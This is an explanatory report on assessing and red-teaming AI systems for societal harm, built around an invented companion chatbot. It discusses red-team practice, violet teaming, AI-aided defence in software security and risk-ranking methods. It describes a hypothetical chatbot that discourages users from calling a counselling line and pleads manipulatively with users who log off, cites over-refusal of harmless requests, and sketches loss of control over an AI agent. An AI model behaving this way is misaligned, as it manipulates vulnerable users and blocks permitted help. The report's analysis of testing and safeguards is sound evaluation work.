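Errors in scoring matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose a program judges 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a real fault. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, or 999 conversations. More than nine out of ten of its 1,089 flags are therefore false alarms. A report that counted every flag as a fault would put the rate at 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true figure. Readers therefore need to know who checked the flags, how often two checkers agreed, and whether anybody read a sample of the conversations the program did not flag.

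The right baseline depends on the harm. For dangerous instructions, it is what a person could do without the chatbot. For the companion, it might be the previous version, a rival app, or what distressed people do on nights when they have no app. If the companion supports calling the counselling line in 90 per cent of conversations, it does better than a rival that does so in 60 per cent, but the result is still poor if most of those people would have rung without an app.

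Repetition is necessary because chance strongly affects small tests. In the invented retest after a fix, the character discouraged the call in 6 of 72 conversations with new wording, compared with 9 of 72 in the original test. That is a fall of a third, but even if both sets were random samples, the 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 6. The fix may have done nothing for users who phrase things differently, and the team would need several hundred more conversations to find out.

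### When testing comes last

Sound calculations don't make a red-team exercise informative if managers didn't want to find problems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. The researchers call this treating the red team as "the last pass". Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and delays the launch.

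Some managers pressured the testers directly. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In another project, testers broke into weather prediction software and found that they could pause its sensors. They also produced fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be good publicity. When the managers understood what the break-in meant, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defending team could not fix it.

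The testers were often in a weak position to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds that the companion's revenue target rewards manipulative replies to users saying goodbye is unlikely to tell the person who set the target.

Working closely with the developers can also narrow what testers look for. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests, and become less creative. This is a drawback of using internal testers, though they have better access.

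The obvious remedy is to start earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on quite different evidence, from 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds Data & Society, one of the two organisations behind the study, summarises its two main conclusions in *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*. One is that red teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development. The other is that public red-teaming events can teach people about the limits of AI tools, which has some value even when the testers find no new fault.

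For the companion, starting earlier might mean testing an early draft of the log-off message. If a tester says at that stage, "this sounds like a jealous boyfriend", fixing it would take the developer an afternoon.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Even an early start helps only if the team looks for the right things. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, from a list compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. At a social media company, each of four team members watched for a separate set of keywords, and their meetings covered only those words. A companion chatbot could pass such a test while telling a lonely man that his friends don't understand him, since none of those words would be on a list.

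Keyword lists appeal to organisations that want to satisfy a regulator with as little effort as possible. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the "second least" compliant firm in the industry. The engineer argued that a safer product would annoy customers and that regulators were unlikely to single the company out. A developer with this attitude could produce a long red-team report every year without making its product safer.

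When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. One tester named teenagers, another named people who are easily deceived, and a third named only customers of the company's own platform. The third definition excludes anyone who calls the counselling line but has never used the companion.

Even with expert advice, a company can miss how users will react to a system. Psychologists advising one company on a therapy chatbot supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but many users found them confusing or irritating when they came from a machine, and the company had to shorten them. It would have learned this sooner by watching users.

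Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and personal introductions. All of them worked in China, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The 17 interviews show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. Still, companies outside China also have launch dates and junior staff.

The researchers and engineers who build standard collections of test prompts also define harm in different ways. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, the study of 22 such practitioners, compares four widely used collections. In AdvBench, an answer is harmful if it breaks the model's own safety rules. In HH-RLHF, harm depends on the preferences of human raters. HarmBench uses a fixed list of harms that includes violence, hate and self-harm. The same model could therefore do well on one collection and badly on another.

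The practitioners' training affected how they understood red teaming. Some treated it as exploration and others as classification, sorting answers into safe and unsafe. The study concludes that their ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. It cites a study in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard American English. A collection of prompts written entirely in the standard dialect could not have revealed this difference.

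Singh and colleagues raise the related question of whether public events treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. If the companion's developer invites lonely people to test the app without pay, then uses their transcripts to reduce its legal risk and changes little else, it has used them as a resource. It would be fairer to let them help decide what counts as a violation and find out afterwards what changed.

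### "Security theater"

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), by a group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group examined six exercises from the first years of modern chatbots, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater" (measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much).

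The evidence mostly concerned vagueness in how the six red-teaming exercises were run and reported. They had different goals, testers and methods, and no shared standard for reporting. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three exercises, and the full set, 38,961 attacks, from only one. Nobody gave the complete cost. Developers often didn't describe their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems had been fixed. Paid members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested.

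All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest one reason. An internal team may never recommend stopping a launch because its employer wants to go ahead, while an external team may recommend it but has no power to enforce it. The warning about incentives is fair, but six releases are weak evidence that the exercises were for show, since developers may have been right to fix the faults and release the models. A better test is whether anyone wrote down beforehand what result would delay the launch.

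The criticism was also narrower than its slogan suggested. In all six cases, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues wanted developers to keep red teaming, with clearer rules and alongside other evaluations. They also accepted that companies might do good work without publishing it.

Feffer and colleagues' recommendation to shift testing towards harms that nearly everyone would reject needs care when the subject is societal harm, because most societal harms are disputed. They separate agreed risks, such as leaking private information, from risks on which people disagree, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the agreed kind. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong, partly because efforts to prevent disputed harms can make models too cautious, and they cite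 a model that refused to say where to buy a can of coke. But a team that tested only for agreed harms would leave out, for example, an AI companion that replaces some friendships, because people disagree about whether that is harmful. A team can avoid much of the problem with disputed harms, and still test for them, by writing down its definition of harm beforehand with the people affected.

### Testing models and missing institutions

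A deeper objection is that red teamers test the wrong thing, since no prompt will reveal the council's budget rule. On this view, a clean red-team report can do harm, because a busy official may read "the model passed" as "the product is safe for the city". Majumdar and colleagues make a version of this objection when they criticise a narrow focus on models. The adversarial tradition may be partly to blame, since it leads testers to concentrate on hostile users rather than ordinary ones.

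Some critics want to widen the exercise. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes testing complete systems as well as models, and acknowledges healthy scepticism about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* goes further and proposes building tests around the setting in which people use a system, using definitions of harm from people who know that setting. For the companion, a wider exercise could include the council's budget officer and last year's accounts, and would begin to resemble the tabletop exercise.

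Others would keep red teaming narrow and use other methods alongside it. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as one small part of a larger set of tools, though they also want it to involve more than technical testing. Weidinger and colleagues' three levels of evaluation also support this approach.

The case for a narrow exercise is that others can check its claims. A claim such as "The character discouraged the call in 9 of 72 conversations" is either true or false, and another team can repeat the test. "We red-teamed the effect on the city" could mean almost anything, which is the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues objected to. The case for a wide exercise is that organisations often pay for one exercise and skip the rest. If only the red team has a budget and scheduled time before launch, nobody will look at the council unless the red team does.

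The two sides are partly arguing about different stages. A red team should consider a wide range of possible harms when choosing what to test, and should involve people from the institutions at risk. Its report should then claim only what the tests showed, and specify which steps of a harm scenario they covered. For the counselling line, the report could state that testers measured how the character responds to people who mention calling, but that nobody has yet checked how the council would react to a fall in calls, so that officials know whom to contact next.

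### Questions to put to a red-team report

Feffer and colleagues ended their study with questions for a red team to answer before, during and after its work. The list below adapts some of them for a reader who sees only the finished report, and adds others. The answers are invented, and each should prompt the reader to ask a follow-up question.

| Question | An answer that should worry the reader |
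|---|---|
| Which version did the team test, and will users get the same one? | "The model passed in March. We added the memory feature in April." |
| What harm was the team looking for, and who defined it? | "Anything inappropriate, in line with our policy." |
| Which steps of the harm scenario did the tests leave out? | "The testing was comprehensive." |
| Who were the testers, and how long did they have? | "A diverse group of experts, over an intensive afternoon." |
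| Where did the prompts come from, and how many did the team discard? | "We selected the most realistic examples." |
| What counts as one attempt, and how many were there? | "The attack success rate was 2 per cent." |
| Who scored the replies, and how often did they disagree? | "An automated judge scored them all." |
| What is the result being compared with? | "It's a big improvement." |
| How often did each failure recur when the team repeated the prompt? | "We couldn't reproduce it, so we closed the ticket." |
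| If the team found nothing, how common could the fault still be? | "We found no evidence of a problem." |
| What result would have delayed the launch, and who had agreed to that in advance? | "We would have discussed it." |
| What did the developer change, and who tested the change with new wording? | "Engineering has addressed all the findings." |
| What may the testers say in public? | "They've signed the usual agreement." |

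## Violet teaming: using the system to strengthen what it threatens

The companion's developer would learn from a good red-team report how often the character discourages people from calling the counselling line, and could then fix the character. But a character that never discouraged anyone might still draw callers away just by being friendly and available at four in the morning, and the council might cut the line's funding. To prevent that, somebody has to strengthen the line or change how the council sets its budget.

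### Ovadya's argument

Aviv Ovadya made the general case for violet teaming in *Red Teaming Improved GPT-4. Violet Teaming Goes Even Further*, an essay published in *WIRED* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The essay drew on his work testing the model. He thought the testing was valuable, but he expected many harms to fall on public goods, and a developer can't prevent all of those harms by changing its model. For example, a model that can write a warm letter for a shy man can also write one for a romance fraudster, and the two letters may be identical. Ovadya therefore proposed that developers give early access and resources to people who could use the same model to protect the institutions at risk.

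In his definition, which appears in slides from the US National Academies, violet teaming means working out how a system such as GPT-4 "might harm an institution or public good", then helping people use the same system to build defences for that institution or good. This reverses the red team's task of finding what the system can break, since violet teamers look for ways the system could protect something it might break. It also differs from ordinary blue teaming because the thing to defend belongs to somebody else, who has to want the help.

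Ovadya told Marketplace that many people were calling for slower development, but that the economic incentives weren't there. He therefore wanted society to become more resilient as quickly as possible, and to do as much of that work as it could before release. His argument is partly a concession that development is unlikely to slow. If a developer were willing to wait, institutions would also have more time to prepare.

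### Six steps for the counselling line

A team could put the proposal into practice in six steps:

1. Name the institution and the threat. "The app may harm mental health services" is too vague. "The council may take a fall in calls for a fall in need, and cut the line's funding in its next budget" is specific enough to act on.
2. Find out where AI would help the institution's defenders. Suppose volunteers write a short note after every call, but nobody has time to read 400 notes a week. The companion's model could sort them by seriousness.
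3. Pair people who know the institution with people who can build things. Ovadya calls this a "resilience incubator". Here it might consist of the line's manager, a volunteer, the council's budget officer and two engineers, working together for six weeks.
4. Give them the model before release. The line needs figures from before the launch, or it will have nothing to compare the later ones with.
5. Test the defence as strictly as the red team tested the companion.
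6. Put it into use, with an owner and a budget that will outlast the launch.

The fifth step matters because a bad tool could weaken the line's case. In an invented test, volunteers read one week's 400 notes and judge that 60 of the calls were serious. The model marks 51 of those 60 as serious, along with 34 of the other 340, so it catches 85 per cent of the serious calls and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the rest. If the manager reported the model's total of 85 serious calls to the council, she would overstate the need by more than 40 per cent, and the budget officer would have good reason to distrust her.

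The team can correct for these errors. If *s* is the true share of serious calls and *m* is the share that the model marks, then

*m* = 0.85*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)

and therefore

*s* = (*m* − 0.10)/0.75

In the test week, the model marks 85 of 400 calls, so *m* is 0.2125 and *s* is 0.15, which means 60 serious calls. Suppose that after the launch the line gets only 300 calls a week and the model marks 75 of them. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.20, which is still 60 serious calls. The council's usual figures would show a 25% fall in demand, although as many people in serious trouble were ringing as before.

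The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. Callers' problems and volunteers' notes may change after the launch, so the volunteers should label a new sample every few months. One week's estimate could also easily be off by 15 calls by chance, so the council should see an average over a longer period.

Because the notes describe some of the worst nights of people's lives, the line should remove names before using the tool. Its contract should also prevent the developer from reading the notes or training on them. Otherwise the developer, which competes with the line for callers, would learn what they want.

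### Detecting fraud and supplying context

As an example, Ovadya said in the interview that he wanted tools that could analyze large amounts of text to detect whether someone was using AI to defraud or manipulate people. A dating site, for instance, could use the companion's model to flag conversations that move from affection to a request for money within a few days.

Such a detector couldn't rely only on checking whether a machine wrote the messages, because honest people also use AI to write letters and some fraudsters still write their own. It would have to read private conversations, most of them innocent, and because fraud is rare, many of its alarms would probably be false. Fraudsters can also adapt. If they can test their messages on the detector and it misses one version in ten, someone who tries twenty independent versions has an 88 per cent chance of finding one that passes. The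 site could prevent this by keeping the detector private, but then smaller sites couldn't use it.

Another of Ovadya's examples is a "contextualization engine", which gathers background on something a person has come across. It helps them tell a trustworthy seller or source from a manipulative one, but leaves the judgment to them. If an online lover recommends an investment, the engine might show that the investment firm registered its website last week and that the lover's photograph appears elsewhere under another name.

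The engine can use only what is on record, so a new fraud may look much like a new business, and fraudsters can plant favourable pages. A language model may also invent a complaint about an honest firm. Getting people to consult the engine is harder, because a person in love may not want to. The best time to show the results is probably when the person asks the bank to make the payment, so the system needs the bank's cooperation as well as a good model.

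### Broader uses of the name

Within months, other writers were using "violet teaming" more broadly. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (Titus and Russell, 2023) combines red and blue teaming with attention to social benefit from the start of the design. It applies the idea to biotechnology, where, for example, a model that designs DNA or proteins could screen each sequence for hazards while generating it, instead of having someone check it afterwards.

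This safeguard is sensible, and it uses AI against a danger that AI creates. But it changes the model, and Ovadya's starting point was that such changes would not be enough. It would not make a public health laboratory better prepared for an outbreak. Titus and Russell also want violet teams to study how people act "with, through, and because of" AI, which is closer to Ovadya's concern with institutions, but they report no trial. A later review, *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024), keeps Ovadya's core idea of defence using "the very technology that poses potential security risks".

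The workshop on disease monitoring that Batalis and colleagues ran was, as far as they know, the first attempt to put violet teaming into practice. It only partly fits Ovadya's definition, because the technology was imaginary and nobody could build a defence with it, but the groups included people who knew the institutions. When one group made a promising proposal, its policy experts pointed out that the agency in the scenario lacked the legal powers to carry it out, and the group revised the plan.

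Batalis and colleagues think the method best suits technologies that people will want whatever the risks, and that are advanced enough to assess realistically but still open to change. The companion meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. Its developer is about to launch it, but the council's budget rule can still be changed.

"Violet teaming" can now mean a workshop, a safeguard inside a model or a tool for an institution. When a company says it has "violet-teamed" its product, it helps to ask what new defence now exists.

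### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general case for Ovadya's premise that developers can't prevent every harm by changing their models. One reason is that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a model with a given capability, and some of them will leave out the safeguards. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions can also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may frustrate a terrorist, but it will also frustrate students and doctors.

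Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to reduce the harm that follows from a given capability, on the assumption that people will have it. They divide the route to harm into five stages: somebody develops a system, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can act at the first two stages. The other three call for adaptation, which can mean avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm or remedying its effects. For romance fraud, the measures might be (all invented):

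| Type of measure | Example | Does it use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the system | The companion refuses to write messages asking a new partner for money | It changes the AI itself |
| Avoidance | Dating sites check the identity of new members | Perhaps |
| Defence | A bank delays a large first payment and rings the customer | No |
| Remedy | The bank refunds the victim, and a charity offers support | No |

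Violet teaming, as Ovadya defines it, covers only the adaptations that use the system itself, so a team that considered only these would miss some of the simplest defences.

Adaptation also has to be repeated. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure the results. They define a society's resilience as its capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Their examples include election manipulation and attacks on power grids, but they don't claim that the measures they list would work.

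They also acknowledge that society can be slow to respond. It took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Different groups may understand the problem differently, institutions may lack money or skills, and countries may fail to coordinate. With AI, new problems may arrive before anyone has dealt with the old ones.

### Early access for software defenders

Developers have come closest to carrying out Ovadya's proposal in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and promises access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain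 critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The model soon found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model.

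Fixing the flaws in open-source software went far more slowly. By that date Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a public Claude model on their own code had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The two figures may cover different kinds of flaw, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that companies can fix their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process.

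By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects, an average of seven or eight per project. It knew of fixes for 629, or 12 per cent. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so a volunteer fixing seven in turn would need more than three months.

The low figure has other explanations too. Maintainers had received some of the reports only recently, and 3,225 of the 5,087 had not been independently checked before they were sent, so those may include false alarms. But outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 94 per cent were real. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers.

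Slow reporting can also waste the work of finding a flaw. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. When VulnCheck examined the records, Anthropic had reported less than 10 per cent of its findings.

Project Glasswing's method fits Ovadya's definition well, since Anthropic recognised a danger, gave defenders the same system before general release and paid for much of its use. The project fits less well in what it protects. Open-source software is close to a public good because almost everyone depends on it, but many of the partners are large companies securing their own products. The example closest to Ovadya's concern with fraud came from a partner bank, where the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic does not say how much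 of this the model did and how much the bank's staff did.

OpenAI chose wider access. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how, in April, the company expanded a programme it had begun in February to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams whose identity and work it checks. Those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI also reports that its code-checking product had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws. The programme fits the definition of violet teaming on access and resources. It fits only partly on timing, because GPT-5.4 was already on sale, although OpenAI presented the programme as preparation for stronger models due within months.

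### Who gets the head start

Early access means somebody has to choose which defenders get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for its model. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had access. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose new partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools.

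Choosing by scale makes sense when access is scarce, but a counselling line that serves one city would never qualify. OpenAI sets objective criteria and automates the checks, because it thinks no company should decide centrally who may defend themselves. Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction, and in October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. The companies still write the criteria. Ovadya thought neither open access for everyone nor trust in corporations was enough, and preferred to let a representative sample of the public set the limits.

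The funding raises a similar problem, because much of it comes as credits for computing. Anthropic's original commitment included up to $25 in credits for every dollar in donations. A second scheme, the Defender Advantage Fund, offers another $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI has a $10 million grant programme for cybersecurity. Credits help a team that has people but can't afford the computing, but many open-source maintainers are short of people and already have more reports than they can handle. Models can write fixes as well as find flaws, which helps, but somebody still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything.

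All of this money is for software security. A counselling line or a local newspaper would need some other source.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run code on a website's server without logging in. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

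Being first did not stop attackers from trying to exploit the flaws before the fixes were ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. The attackers may have heard about the flaws early or found them on their own.

Then website operators had to install the fixes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, but Arghire notes that many servers were running outdated versions. Mass attacker activity began soon after the release.

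The discovery fits Ovadya's idea because researchers used AI to protect something much of the public depends on. The defence only partly succeeded, since many operators were not ready to use what the researchers had found. Suppose the counselling line's website runs on PHP and the volunteer who built it has moved away. A model that finds flaws would be less useful to the line than a list of its software and the phone number of someone who can update it.

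### Attackers may still be faster

An early start helps defenders only if it gives them enough time to finish the work. With software, they have to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get people to install it, while an attacker only has to find or hear about the flaw and use it on someone who hasn't installed the fix. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but probably not enough for all its users to update. CyberScoop cites a report by three security organisations which concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

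Defenders have advantages in software. They can often read the code, a finding is usually easy to verify, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Anthropic hopes these advantages will give defenders a permanent lead, and the early numbers make that more plausible than it was in 2023. But they are weak evidence for violet teaming outside software, where problems such as lost trust in a newspaper or loneliness across a thousand cities can't be repaired by distributing a single fix.

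The counselling line has a deadline even though it has no attacker. With access three months before launch, it could finish the sorting tool, which takes six weeks, but could not recruit and train new volunteers, which takes nine months. The tool is therefore the better choice at first, even if extra volunteers would help more in the long run.

### When a simpler defence works better

Ovadya's definition requires the defence to use the same system, which can lead a team to build software it does not need. In the disease-monitoring workshop, one group imagined an attacker who broke into the system and planted a false laboratory result. Better security would make this harder but not impossible, so the group proposed that staff telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. The group thought of this only when they considered how people would use the system as well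 as the system itself.

The council could protect the counselling line in much the same way, by not basing its funding on the number of calls. This would require building nothing and would work against every companion app on the market. The sorting tool is still useful if the council refuses, or if it agrees but then has to measure need another way. The team should look for a simple remedy first and use the model where it adds something, such as reading notes that nobody has time to read.

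An AI defence can also fail in the same way as the system it guards against. If the companion's model tends to overlook quiet distress in conversation, it may also overlook it in the volunteers' notes. The volunteers would find this in their hand-labelled sample only if they looked for it, so they should check separately how many of the calmer-sounding serious calls the model caught.

### Selling the cure

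A company that creates a danger and then sells protection from it has an awkward incentive, because it can sell more protection if the danger looks worse. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that provides its security models through firms such as Accenture, IBM and PwC. Those firms keep the access, and their customers get the models' help through the firms' products and services. Anthropic's partners were due to pay for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

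This doesn't prove bad faith. Software had flaws long before these models existed, other companies will build similar models, and organisations without security experts probably need a firm to help them. A developer also knows earlier than anyone else what its model can do. But the arrangement affects which defences get built, because developers have a commercial reason to support tools that run on their own models and much less reason to support a telephone call or a change in a budget rule.

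The companion's developer could easily do the same. It might offer the counselling line a discounted companion for callers in the queue and call this a defence. Callers would get used to the app while they waited, and the line would be recruiting customers for the product that threatens it. The line's manager should be able to refuse that offer without losing the other help. She should also ask for three years of funding in cash and the right to run the sorting tool on another company's model, so the line can keep using the tool if the developer raises its prices or closes.

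## From findings to safeguards and a release decision

The companion's team now has twelve harm scenarios, a red-team report, three signs to watch and a plan for the counselling line's sorting tool. It still has to decide which harms matter most, what to do about each, and whether the remaining risk is small enough to open the app to a million people.

### Ranking the harms

Many organisations rank risks on a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against consequence. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend it to developers of advanced AI because it is easy to use and lets people compare very different risks. But they also point out some pitfalls.

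A risk's rating depends on how finely a team divides its risks. Suppose the counselling line could close by three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each route looks unlikely when listed separately, but the chance that the line closes by at least one of them is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). Adding up the scores can also mislead. A 4 for consequence is worse than a 2 but need not be twice as bad, so two minor risks don't necessarily equal one moderate risk.

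Likelihood is often the least reliable number on the grid, because nobody has seen the event happen. Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability, which depends largely on what safeguards exist and how well they work. The line has four volunteers a night and one funder, so it is clearly vulnerable, even though nobody knows how likely the council is to cut its funding.

For societal harm, a team should also consider reach and reversibility. Both appear in the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, along with the speed of a harm and its power to set off others, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Part of the companion's ranking might look like this (all invented):

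| Harm | Severity | Reach | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council closes the line's night shift | High | Every caller in the city | Slowly, since new volunteers need nine months | Weak |
| The character discourages a call for help | High | Up to 1,250 conversations a week | Not if the user comes to harm | Good on the replies, weak on what users do next |
| The character reveals a secret to a user's partner | High | Few users | No | Testers have shown that it can happen |
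| The character pleads with users who log off | Moderate | Most users | Mostly | Good |

The night shift comes first even though the evidence is weak. Uncertainty about a severe harm is a reason to investigate further or proceed slowly. A team that treats uncertain harms as unlikely will rank most societal harms at the bottom of its list.

### Safeguards, owners and residual risk

Each harm then needs a safeguard, which can be in the model, the product, the terms of access or society. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collects 831 measures from 13 documents, but those documents propose measures for organisations to take, so they are unlikely to include a change to a city's budget rule.

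*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* uses Hurricane Katrina to explain why safeguards in society matter. After the levees in New Orleans broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But the deaths of nearly 1,400 people also resulted from weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees would not repair. Similarly, a developer that fixes only its model leaves the weaknesses in society that contribute to harm.

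| Harm | Safeguard | Where it works | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character discourages a call | Train it to support the call | Model | Head of engineering |
| The character reveals a secret | Let users lock the app and delete conversations | Product | Head of product |
| Teenagers become dependent | Admit only adults at first, and check ages | Terms of access | Head of trust and safety |
| The council closes the night shift | Agree two years' funding that doesn't depend on calls | Society | Partnerships manager and the council's budget officer |

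An owner needs the power and the money to act. The last row has two owners because the developer's manager can't bind the council, and the budget officer can't spend the developer's money.

The residual risk is the harm that the safeguards don't prevent. The team should describe it specifically enough for an outsider to dispute, rather than just calling it "low". For example, the team could write, "After the fix, the character discourages a call in about 2 per cent of the 10,000 weekly conversations in which a distressed user mentions the line. That is about 200 conversations a week, but it could be 500. The people at risk are users in distress. The chief executive accepts this risk until 1 March." Naming the people at risk makes it harder to forget that the chief executive is not one of them, and the date means that someone has to review the risk again.

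### Bow-tie analysis

A bow-tie diagram shows whether the safeguards cover the whole route to a harm. The team writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Lines connect the event to each cause and consequence, forming the shape of a bow tie. The team then adds preventive barriers between the causes and the event, which should stop the event, and reactive barriers between the event and the consequences, which should limit the damage.

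*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Red teaming and limits on computing power are among the barriers on the left, and internationally coordinated shutdown procedures are among those on the right. For the companion, the event could be "the line loses a quarter of its night-time callers":

| Causes | Preventive barriers | Reactive barriers | Consequences |
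|---|---|---|---|
| The character discourages calls | Training and weekly tests | Funding that doesn't depend on calls | The council cuts the budget |
| The app is free and answers at once | A button that rings the line | Training days and shorter shifts | Volunteers lose interest and leave |
| Users believe the app is a counsellor | A plain notice at sign-up | A backup line in the next city | Callers find nobody there |

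A more thorough version adds whatever could make each barrier fail. For example, a new council could cancel the funding agreement, so the line might ask for the money in advance. The interview guide in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers of AI agents, also has participants describe the difficulties and trade-offs of each preventive control they have used. An obvious difficulty with the button is that too many users might press it.

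That trade-off shows the main weakness of the bow tie method. Koessler and Schuett warn that it assumes a straight chain from cause to consequence and ignores interactions, including those between barriers. In the tabletop exercise, a fix to the character flooded the line with calls, so the fix was a barrier in one diagram and a cause in another.

For complicated cases, they suggest a more demanding technique, system-theoretic process analysis. It treats safety as a matter of controllers acting on feedback, and looks for ways the feedback could mislead them. In an aircraft example, wheel-speed signals briefly fall to zero during a skid, and two braking controllers misinterpret them. Similarly, the council controls the line's funding and uses the number of calls as feedback, but the companion makes that number misleading. This analysis makes a better measure of need the obvious fix, which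 a team could easily miss if it thought only about adding barriers.

### When barriers miss the same cases

A row of barriers looks reassuring on a diagram. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a month to use the companion for romance fraud. A filter stops 90 per cent of them, and staff who review accounts stop half of the rest:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 500

This is correct only if the reviewers catch half of the attempts that got past the filter. The 50 per cent figure may come from a test on attempts of every kind, most of which the filter would have stopped. If the filter and the reviewers rely on the same signs, such as a request for money from a new account, a fraudster who uses an old account and writes about "help with the hospital" will get past both.

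If the reviewers catch only 10 per cent of the attempts that beat the filter, 900 get through each month. If they catch none, 1,000 get through, twice the original estimate, and the second barrier adds only expense and false confidence.

The remedy is to test each barrier on the cases the previous one missed. A barrier is also more likely to help if it uses different information. For instance, a bank sees payments, which the companion's developer never sees.

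### Release options, from 2019 to now

The decision to release is rarely a plain yes or no. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, made this point about research on fake audio, video, images and text, at a time when researchers were arguing over whether to publish such work at all. They divided the decision into what to release, when and to whom:

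| Choice | Some of their options | A version for the companion |
|---|---|---|
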